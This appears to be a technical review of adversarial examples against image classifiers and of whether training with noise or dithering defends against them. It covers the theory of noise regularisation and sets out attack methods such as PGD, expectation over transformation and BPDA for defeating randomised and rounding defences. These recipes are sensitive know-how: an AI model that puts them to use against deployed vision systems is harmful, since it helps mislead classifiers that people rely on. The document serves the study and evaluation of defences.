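# Noise and Dithering in Training as Defences Against Adversarial Images

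## What are adversarial examples, and where do noise and dithering come in?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. A classifier here is a neural network that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was under two grey levels on a scale of 256, which a viewer can hardly detect. In tests on handwritten digits, images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on entirely different examples.

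Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some of the simplest add random noise to the training images, in the hope that the network learns to give slightly different versions of a picture the same label. Others dither the image, which reduces it to a few brightness levels while preserving the average brightness of small areas. Dithering does this by using noise or by spreading each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. Whether such a defence works depends on how large a change the attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and whether the noise or dithering stays on after training.

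### From pixels to a label

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, is often used to test defences. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to give a range of 0 to 1.

The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set it out, the softmax function then turns the logits z into scores p that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

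pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest score becomes the label.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, which is close to 0 when the score is close to 1 and grows without limit as the score falls to 0. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

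Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny adjustments are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, then adding a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. When no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, the rise is about 96m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

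Random changes rarely line up with the weights in this way. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still labelled about half correctly. It mislabelled all of their adversarial versions, whose perturbations were about a sixteenth of that size. Theorists are still studying how general the problem is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers that slides small filters across the picture.

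### How large a change counts as small

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly. A second image x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it wrongly, its pixel values are valid, and its distance from x is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Writing δ for x′ − x, the two common distances are

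L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately and lets the attacker change all of them. With ε = 8/255, a value that starts at grey level 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. An L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 grey levels in all 3,072 values, or 127 levels in a single one.

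Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the budgets used on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers: L∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100; L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10; and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These budgets are conventions, and a real attacker need not respect them. Carlini and Wagner noted that no such distance perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the use of these budgets in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a classifier that fails within such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

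A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

### Computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument directly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of the full permitted size:

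x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the loss were linear around the image, this would be the worst change within the L∞ budget. On a real network the slope alters along the way, and a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of two grey levels with a budget of eight on CIFAR-10. Seven steps in one direction would move a value by 14 levels, but clipping limits the change to eight. They started each run from a random point within the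 budget. For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the perturbation becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to that length.

PGD can fail even when a model isn't robust. Croce and Hein identified two causes, a badly chosen step size and a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident. Rescaling the logits can produce that confidence without changing any predicted labels. Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000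 random trials per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and RobustBench ranks its models by it.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the network's weights to compute gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights and knows what defence is in place. Carlini and colleagues argue that every defence should be tested against such attacks. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Under this principle, the attacker of a noisy defence knows how the noise is drawn, and only the values of the next draw stay secret.

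In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the target network's weights builds the adversarial example on another network, the source, and uses it against the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that this can require little. They sent 800 images to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, used the returned labels to train a simple source model, and built adversarial examples on it. These fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google one 88.94%. Transfer is not always this reliable. When Szegedy and colleagues compared pairs of small digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the images carried over, depending on the pair.

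A query attack uses the target's answers to repeated queries instead of a source model. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that don't use the target's weights, includes 29 query attacks and separates those that use the class scores from those that use only the final label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original photograph. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong.

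Knowing the defence is separate from knowing the weights. An oblivious attacker may have every weight but computes the attack as though the defence were absent, whereas an adaptive attacker designs the attack around it. Papers name these cases inconsistently. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the weights but is unaware of the defence. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for the attacker in its main experiments, though those attacks ignore the dithering, and tests an "informed" attacker separately. In this report's terms, the gray-box attacker and the white-box attacker are both oblivious.

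### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the defence against which researchers usually measure the others. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated afresh as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for a given image. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels. For each batch, the training program runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images with their original labels. With seven PGD steps, each update needs seven additional gradient computations, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

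Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions because it shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

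### Four ways to use noise or dithering

Noise training replaces the maximum over δ in that formula with an average over random δ, which takes almost no computation. This describes only training. A defender must also decide what to do with an image when the classifier is in use, and papers often treat designs that differ in this choice as the same.

| Design | Images in training | Images in use | Same input, same label? |
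|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training only | Noisy | Unchanged | Yes |
| Noise in training and in use | Noisy | Noisy, with a fresh draw each time | Not always |
| Fixed transformation in use only | Unchanged | Transformed | Yes |
| Same fixed transformation in both | Transformed | Transformed | Yes |

A classifier trained with noise but run without it is an ordinary network. An attacker who has the weights can compute its exact gradients, so any protection has to come from the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such networks for comparison with adversarial training, adding to each pixel either ε or −ε at random, or a random value in between.

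When a classifier keeps adding random noise after training, the gradient for one draw of the noise may be a poor guide to the next, and an attack has to succeed over draws that nobody can predict. The classifier can therefore resist a standard attack either because training improved its weights or merely because the randomness disrupted the attacker's calculation. In the second case, an adaptive attack can allow for the randomness.

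Researchers hoped that a perturbation of a few grey levels would disappear when dithering rounded the pixels, because the gaps between the remaining levels are much wider. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had applied the same reasoning to plain rounding, arguing that 256 levels per colour are more than anyone needs to recognise an object and that the extra levels give an attacker room to alter the image. It left the classifier unchanged and modified only the input. Belousov and colleagues do the same with dithering, placing it in front of large vision networks that are too expensive to retrain. Because these networks have never learned from dithered pictures, dithering can reduce their accuracy on clean images as well as weaken the attack.

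Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, dithered images during both training and testing so that the network could learn to recognise dithered images. Their full method also includes adversarial training, so a fair test of what dithering adds would compare it with an adversarially trained network that has no dithering, rather than with an undefended one.

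Guo and colleagues first tested image transformations on ImageNet by applying them to the inputs of a network trained on ordinary photographs, with an attacker who had that network's weights. They then tested networks trained on transformed images, but the attacker still worked from the ordinary network, which made it a transfer attack. Both the training data and the attacker's knowledge changed, so comparing these two experiments alone cannot show what training on transformed images contributes. In a further experiment, the attacker had the weights of the networks trained on transformed images.

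## What does training on noisy images do to a classifier?

When a classifier trains with noise but runs without it, any protection must come from its weights. The mathematics of how noise affects those weights predates the study of adversarial examples in deep networks, and it gives a fairly definite prediction of how much protection the noise provides.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Let ξ be the noise added to an image x. Each of its d entries is an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On the scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 means a typical change of about 25 grey levels per pixel value. Noise training minimises the loss averaged over ξ. When the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss at the noisy image from its slope and curvature at the clean one:

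L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Averaging over the noise removes the slope terms, because each ξᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. The curvature terms with i ≠ j also average to zero, while ξᵢ² averages to σ². This leaves

𝔼[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the added term does. Take a network with output f(x), a target t and the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − t)². Differentiating this loss twice turns the added term into

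(σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (σ²/2) (f(x) − t) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The sum of squared slopes is never negative, and it grows as the output becomes more sensitive to the pixel values. The part containing second derivatives can be positive or negative, so lowering it does not necessarily make the network smoother.

Bishop showed that this awkward part drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best output for an image is the average of the targets that go with it. Small noise shifts this optimum by an amount of order σ². The average of f(x) − t is therefore also of order σ², and multiplying it by the σ² in front gives order σ⁴, which the expansion ignores anyway. (Bishop's printed formula gives this part half the coefficient shown here, a slip that makes no difference once the part drops out.) Training with small noise thus has the same solution as training on clean images with an added penalty:

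(σ²/2) ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²

Statisticians call this Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty that favours smooth functions. For a linear output w·x + b, the result is exact at any noise level, and the penalty is (σ²/2)‖w‖².

For cross-entropy, Bishop derived a similar penalty. With two classes and a single logit z that gives a score p, it can be written as

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖∇ₓz(x)‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are tied and about 0.01 when the score is 0.99. The penalty therefore mostly affects images that the network classifies with low confidence. It nearly vanishes on images classified with high confidence, which an attacker can still use as starting points. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which concerns decoding speech from brain recordings, gives a version for many classes. This version holds if the network is nearly linear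 along the noise or if its scores already nearly match the labels, so it becomes more accurate late in training.

Bishop's argument assumes a very large training set, a network flexible enough to reach the optimum, and small noise that averages to zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) makes the same expansion for impulse noise, which wipes out scattered pixels, and finds a slope term as well as the curvature term. Still, measurements on real networks are consistent with Bishop's result. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* describes a method similar to plain noise training, in which networks are trained to give similar scores to clean and noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, these networks had smaller loss gradients and lower curvature than networks trained in the ordinary way.

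### Why the worst change differs from a typical one

The slope terms vanish from the noise calculation because positive and negative changes cancel. An attacker chooses the signs so that they add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculated the resulting rise in the loss for small budgets:

L∞ budget ε: rise ≈ ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

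L2 budget ε: rise ≈ ε ‖∇ₓL‖₂

For small attack sizes ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to adding a penalty to the clean-image loss equal to half the rise in loss that the attack causes. Halving ε halves this penalty, but halving the noise level σ cuts the noise penalty to a quarter, so small noise is a particularly weak substitute for a small attack.

A linear classifier shows how much larger a random change to an image must be than the shortest change that alters its label. Suppose the classifier computes w·x + b and picks the label from the sign. The boundary between the labels is a flat surface, and the shortest route to it runs along w and has length r. A random change instead follows a vector v of length 1. The squares of v's d entries sum to 1, so v's squared component along w averages 1/d, and the component itself is typically about 1/√d. Only that fraction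 of the movement brings the image closer to the boundary, so the random change needs a length of about r√d to reach it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), with explicit upper and lower bounds. The bounds are wide for a single random direction, since some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400 for the ImageNet photographs that Fawzi and colleagues used. A photograph can therefore lie very close to the boundary and still keep its label under clearly visible noise.

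They also considered an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions but picks the best combination. The required length falls to r√(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions available, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, which may still be imperceptible. A mostly random perturbation can therefore still fool the classifier.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and Fawzi and colleagues extended the proof to boundaries that curve only slightly. They compared the √(d/m) rule with measurements on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces as small as one hundredth of the full dimension. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, so treating the boundary as flat is a good approximation for ordinary networks at this scale.

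In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this growth rate to √d. Training usually starts with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to d, so the average size of a weight shrinks as 1/√d, which partly offsets the growth in the number of weights. For random noise of fixed σ, the smaller weights fully offset their larger number, so the effect on the score does not grow with d.

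Rounding error behaves much like random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi used this similarity in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) to predict how coarsely an image could be rounded before a network changed its label. They tested the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, which they also dithered, and found that most kept their labels with only three bits. The photographs contained no adversarial perturbations, so the test measured tolerance to rounding, not resistance to attack.

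### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has d = 3,072 weights, each equal to 1/√d, so the weight vector has length 1. Suppose also that an image lies at an L2 distance of 0.25 from the boundary.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of σ√d ≈ 5.5, which is 22 times the distance to the boundary. But the label depends only on the component of the noise along w, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. This component must exceed 0.25, or 2.5 standard deviations, to change the label, which happens in about 0.6% of draws.

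An attacker could instead change the same image within an L∞ budget. Franceschi and colleagues give the L∞ distance to a flat boundary as the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.25 divided by √3,072 ≈ 55.4, which gives 0.0045, or about 1.2 grey levels. A chosen change of 1.2 levels therefore always changes the predicted class, even though the classifier withstands more than 99% of random changes that typically move each pixel value by 25 levels.

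This classifier would need an L2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 to resist an L∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255. That is about seven times its actual distance. Equal weights are the worst case for a given L2 distance, because every pixel value then contributes fully to the attack. If the weights were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the required distance would be about 1.39.

### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example

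The calculation also runs backwards. Suppose that all misclassified images near x lie on the far side of a flat boundary at distance D. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Noise carries x across the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below t. Solving for D gives the relation that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used:

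D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For a given noise level and error rate, the distance to the nearest error does not depend on the image's dimension, d. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, whether the image has three pixel values or three thousand. The length of the noise grows as √d, so the nearest error looks surprisingly close by comparison when d is large.

Ford and colleagues tested the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest adversarial example. Most images fell close to the line that a half-space would give, both for ordinary networks and for those trained with noise. They argue that strange properties of the boundary are not needed to explain adversarial examples, because the errors in noise already imply that some lie nearby.

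The fit is not perfect. In one ImageNet example, a photograph of a panda, the relation predicted an error labelled "miniature poodle" at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong label, it found "indri" at 0.024. An attacker can use the nearest boundary even if it leads to an error that noise rarely produces, as may have happened here. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than its noise error rate implied.

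The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was a larger exception. It resisted small perturbations well but was only 78.2% accurate in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to threshold its input, which stops small changes to most pixels from having an effect and breaks the assumption of linearity.

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) extended the half-space formula to several classes, each with its own boundary, and compared it with error counts over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the formula was accurate for small σ. It stayed accurate at larger σ in networks trained with a gradient penalty. They describe training with this penalty as equivalent to Gaussian noise training with unlimited noisy copies. Noise training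 may therefore make a network behave more like the linear classifier in the worked example.

For any network, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem in probability, implies that if a fraction μ of noisy copies are misclassified and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance limit is reached when the errors fill a half-space. Ford and colleagues found that the five networks they examined were already close to the limit, so pushing errors much farther from the noisy copies would require fewer errors in noise. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, so it does not by itself determine how far the clean image is from an error.

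Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is a quick way to check other defences. Ford and colleagues did this for several published ImageNet defences, including bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. Other researchers had already found that these defences did not improve adversarial robustness. The check can also be misleading, since it would have rejected the digit classifier's defence, which did work against small perturbations.

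### How much protection to expect

For a linear classifier with equal weights on CIFAR-10, the relation gives the highest error rate in noise that an image can have and still resist a given budget:

| Budget | L2 distance needed | Highest error rate at σ = 0.1 | Highest error rate at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5% | 19% |
| L∞ 2/255 | 0.43 | 7 in a million | 4.1% |
| L2 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 in ten million | 2.3% |
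| L∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | below 10⁻⁶⁷ | 2 in a trillion |

A classifier needs only modest accuracy on noisy images to resist a change of one grey level, but the allowable error rate falls very quickly as the changes get larger. Noise training has trouble reaching such low error rates because the classifier makes too few mistakes to learn from. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, so each image appeared with 200 draws of noise. If one noisy copy in 200 is misclassified, the whole run yields about one mistake on that image. At σ = 0.1, that error rate corresponds to a distance of only 0.26 from the image to the decision boundary. Greater confidence on copies that are already correct still reduces the cross-entropy loss, but Bishop's formula shows that this effect weakens as confidence rises.

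Larger noise causes more mistakes during training, but the network can eliminate them by memorising the training images. With σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' network was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images and 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. Even at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand after noise training. By the half-space relation, each of those images has an error within an L2 distance of 0.31, which is below the standard budget of 0.5.

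For even 1% of noisy copies to cross a boundary 1.74 away, σ would have to be about 0.75, or 191 grey levels. Few details of a 32-by-32 photograph would be visible through that much noise. ImageNet photographs have more pixels over which to average the noise, and noise training reduced clean accuracy on them only modestly, from 75.9% to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8. But the distances needed are also greater. Ford and colleagues calculated that, at σ = 0.6, the error rate on noisy images would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to lie more than 5 away. Their network trained at that noise level had an error rate of 40.3% on noisy test images.

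On CIFAR-10 the accuracy losses were larger and extended to image changes unrelated to noise. When Ford and colleagues slightly reduced the contrast of the test images, an ordinary network was 94.7% accurate, one trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 was 90.5% accurate, and one trained with noise up to σ = 0.4 was 76.5% accurate. At the most severe contrast reduction, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, compared with 19.4% for the network trained with noise up to 0.1 and 18.0% for the one trained with noise up to 0.4.

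In these experiments, noise training increased the distance to the nearest error, but adversarial training increased it more. Noise training did more to raise the noise level that a network could tolerate. The theory would lead us to expect this pattern, with a real gain against changes of one or two grey levels but little at 8/255, unless the noise is large enough to reduce accuracy on clean images or the network stops behaving like a linear one.

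## How does an attacker allow for randomness and rounding?

PGD works as usual on a classifier that uses noise only in training. Noise applied when the classifier is in use makes its gradients random, and rounding makes them zero, so ordinary PGD can fail even when adversarial examples still exist.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper identified three forms of masking.

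Shattered gradients arise when part of the classifier has no derivative or a wrong one. Rounding is the clearest example, because a rounded pixel value stays constant while the original moves between two thresholds, then jumps. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the path from the loss to the pixels, so a single zero makes the product zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

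Stochastic gradients change from draw to draw because randomness stays on in use.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly passes an image through a network to clean it. If each pass multiplied the gradient by 0.8, fifty passes would shrink it to about 1/70,000 of its size, and a factor of 1.2 would make it about 9,000 times larger. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through these passes by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z and differentiates only through h and the classifier.

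Later work has added other causes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a tool for testing robustness, cites research on imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attacker's loss outweighs another.

### Averaging over random draws

The standard answer to stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial images that still work after a change of angle or viewpoint, and Athalye and colleagues applied it to randomised defences. Let t be a random transformation, such as adding noise. The attacker looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over all draws of t:

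max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 𝔼ₜ [ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ]

If t is smooth, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. Combined with PGD, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw n transformations t₁, …, tₙ.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ = ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x′), y) for each one.
3. Average them: ḡ = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.
4. Take a step: x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(ḡ) ).
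5. Return to step 1 with new draws, until the loss stops rising.

An attacker needs to make new random draws each time, because a perturbation found by reusing a small set may work only on that set. The original tests of one random-resizing defence had this flaw.

To see how much the averaging helps, suppose the gradient for one pixel value is roughly Gaussian across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so its sign is right with probability Φ(0.1√n). If every pixel value behaves like this and the loss is linear, each wrong sign cancels the gain from a right one, so a step achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of the best possible rise in loss, where p is the probability of a right sign.

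| Draws per step | Right sign | Share of the best possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Extra steps can partly replace extra draws per step, because each step uses fresh randomness. If the true gradient stayed the same, there would be about a 79% chance that most of 101 single-draw steps pointed the right way. An attack with few steps and one draw per step can therefore make a randomised classifier look much more robust than it is.

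The number of draws needed varies. Athalye and colleagues found ten enough for a defence that randomly switches off neurons. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, saw no consistent gain beyond 100 draws. Their target adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers by a rule that is not smooth. They measured accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 as they strengthened the attack:

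| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Also replacing the combining rule with a plain average | 32.6% |
| Also using EOT | 27.5% |
| Also tuning the steps, draws and loss | 11.3% |

EOT alone removed about five percentage points, much less than replacing the combining rule did. But the last row also includes more draws, so the table understates the total effect of averaging.

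Averaging over n random draws multiplies the computation in each step by n. With 400 steps and 100 draws, the upper end of what Zhang and colleagues used, an attack needs 40,000 gradient computations per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra computation should not count as robustness, since a defence that takes ten times as long to break can still be broken. Averaging takes little programming effort. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with a wrapper that makes a classifier return averaged predictions and gradients.

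### A smooth stand-in for rounding

Plain rounding gives the same zero gradient on every draw, so averaging does not help. Athalye and colleagues solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real classifier forwards, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.

In the simplest case, the smooth function is the identity. If q is the rounding step and f the rest of the classifier, then q(x) is close to x, and the attacker treats the derivative of q as 1:

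∇ₓ f(q(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = q(x)

The attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient with respect to the rounded pixels, and uses it to adjust the original ones. This is the straight-through estimator, which researchers already used to train networks containing operations like rounding. It works because the graph of rounding to K levels is a staircase whose steps are as high as they are wide, so the slope is zero on each step but averages 1 over the whole staircase.

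An attacker can't use the identity function as a substitute when a defence's output looks nothing like its input. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with a ramp that stays at zero up to the entry's threshold and then rises with the pixel value. The defence had 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, and BPDA reduced this to 0%.

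BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are only approximate. Athalye and colleagues also found that using the smooth function in both directions was much less effective than using it only for the gradient. Zhang and colleagues' attack is a partial exception, since they replaced the combining rule in both directions and the resulting images still fooled the real classifier.

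The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity, which is a worse approximation when the rounding is coarse. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 grey levels apart. Under an L∞ budget of eight grey levels, a pixel value can cross a threshold in the desired direction only if it starts within eight grey levels of it. About 22% of evenly spread values do, but the estimator gives the other 78% just as much weight. This matters little under an L∞ budget, because each value has its own limit. Under an L2 budget, all the changes share one total length, so changes that cross no threshold leave less for the values near one. An attacker could do better in the L2 case by replacing the identity with a smooth curve that is steep near the thresholds and flat elsewhere.

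### When the rounding is random too

Random dithering adds noise and then rounds, so the attacker has to combine EOT with the straight-through estimator. EOT alone fails because it averages gradients that rounding has made zero. The average output still changes smoothly with the input. If the defence adds noise drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 to a pixel value v between 0 and 1, then rounds to 0 or 1, the result is 1 with probability v. The average output is therefore v, and its slope is 1, which is the slope the straight-through estimator supplies.

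The combined estimate is exact on average if the classifier's score f is linear in the pixel value. Otherwise it can be off. As v changes, the true average score changes at the rate f(1) − f(0), whereas the estimator averages the slopes at the two ends:

(1 − v) f′(0) + v f′(1)

If f is flat near 0 and 1 but rises steeply in between, the estimate is close to zero even though the true effect is large. More levels bring the ends closer together and reduce this error.

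Dithering that spreads rounding errors to neighbouring pixels is harder to allow for, because a small change to one pixel can flip many later ones. Applying the straight-through estimator at every rounding step does not capture this effect. Under the estimator, the rounded value changes by exactly as much as the unrounded one, so the error between them appears constant and no effect passes to the neighbours. The calculation then reduces to the identity for the whole image, which is a crude approximation for individual pixels but a reasonable one for the average brightness of small areas.

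### Checks on an evaluation

An attack that uses EOT and BPDA can still fail because of poor settings or a programming error. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness first. The evaluator uses one random draw for both the attack and the test, and confirms that the attack succeeds. If it fails, something other than randomness is blocking it. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the randomness, the loss became much smoother but still had a local minimum that could trap the attack. They traced the remaining masking to the combining rule.

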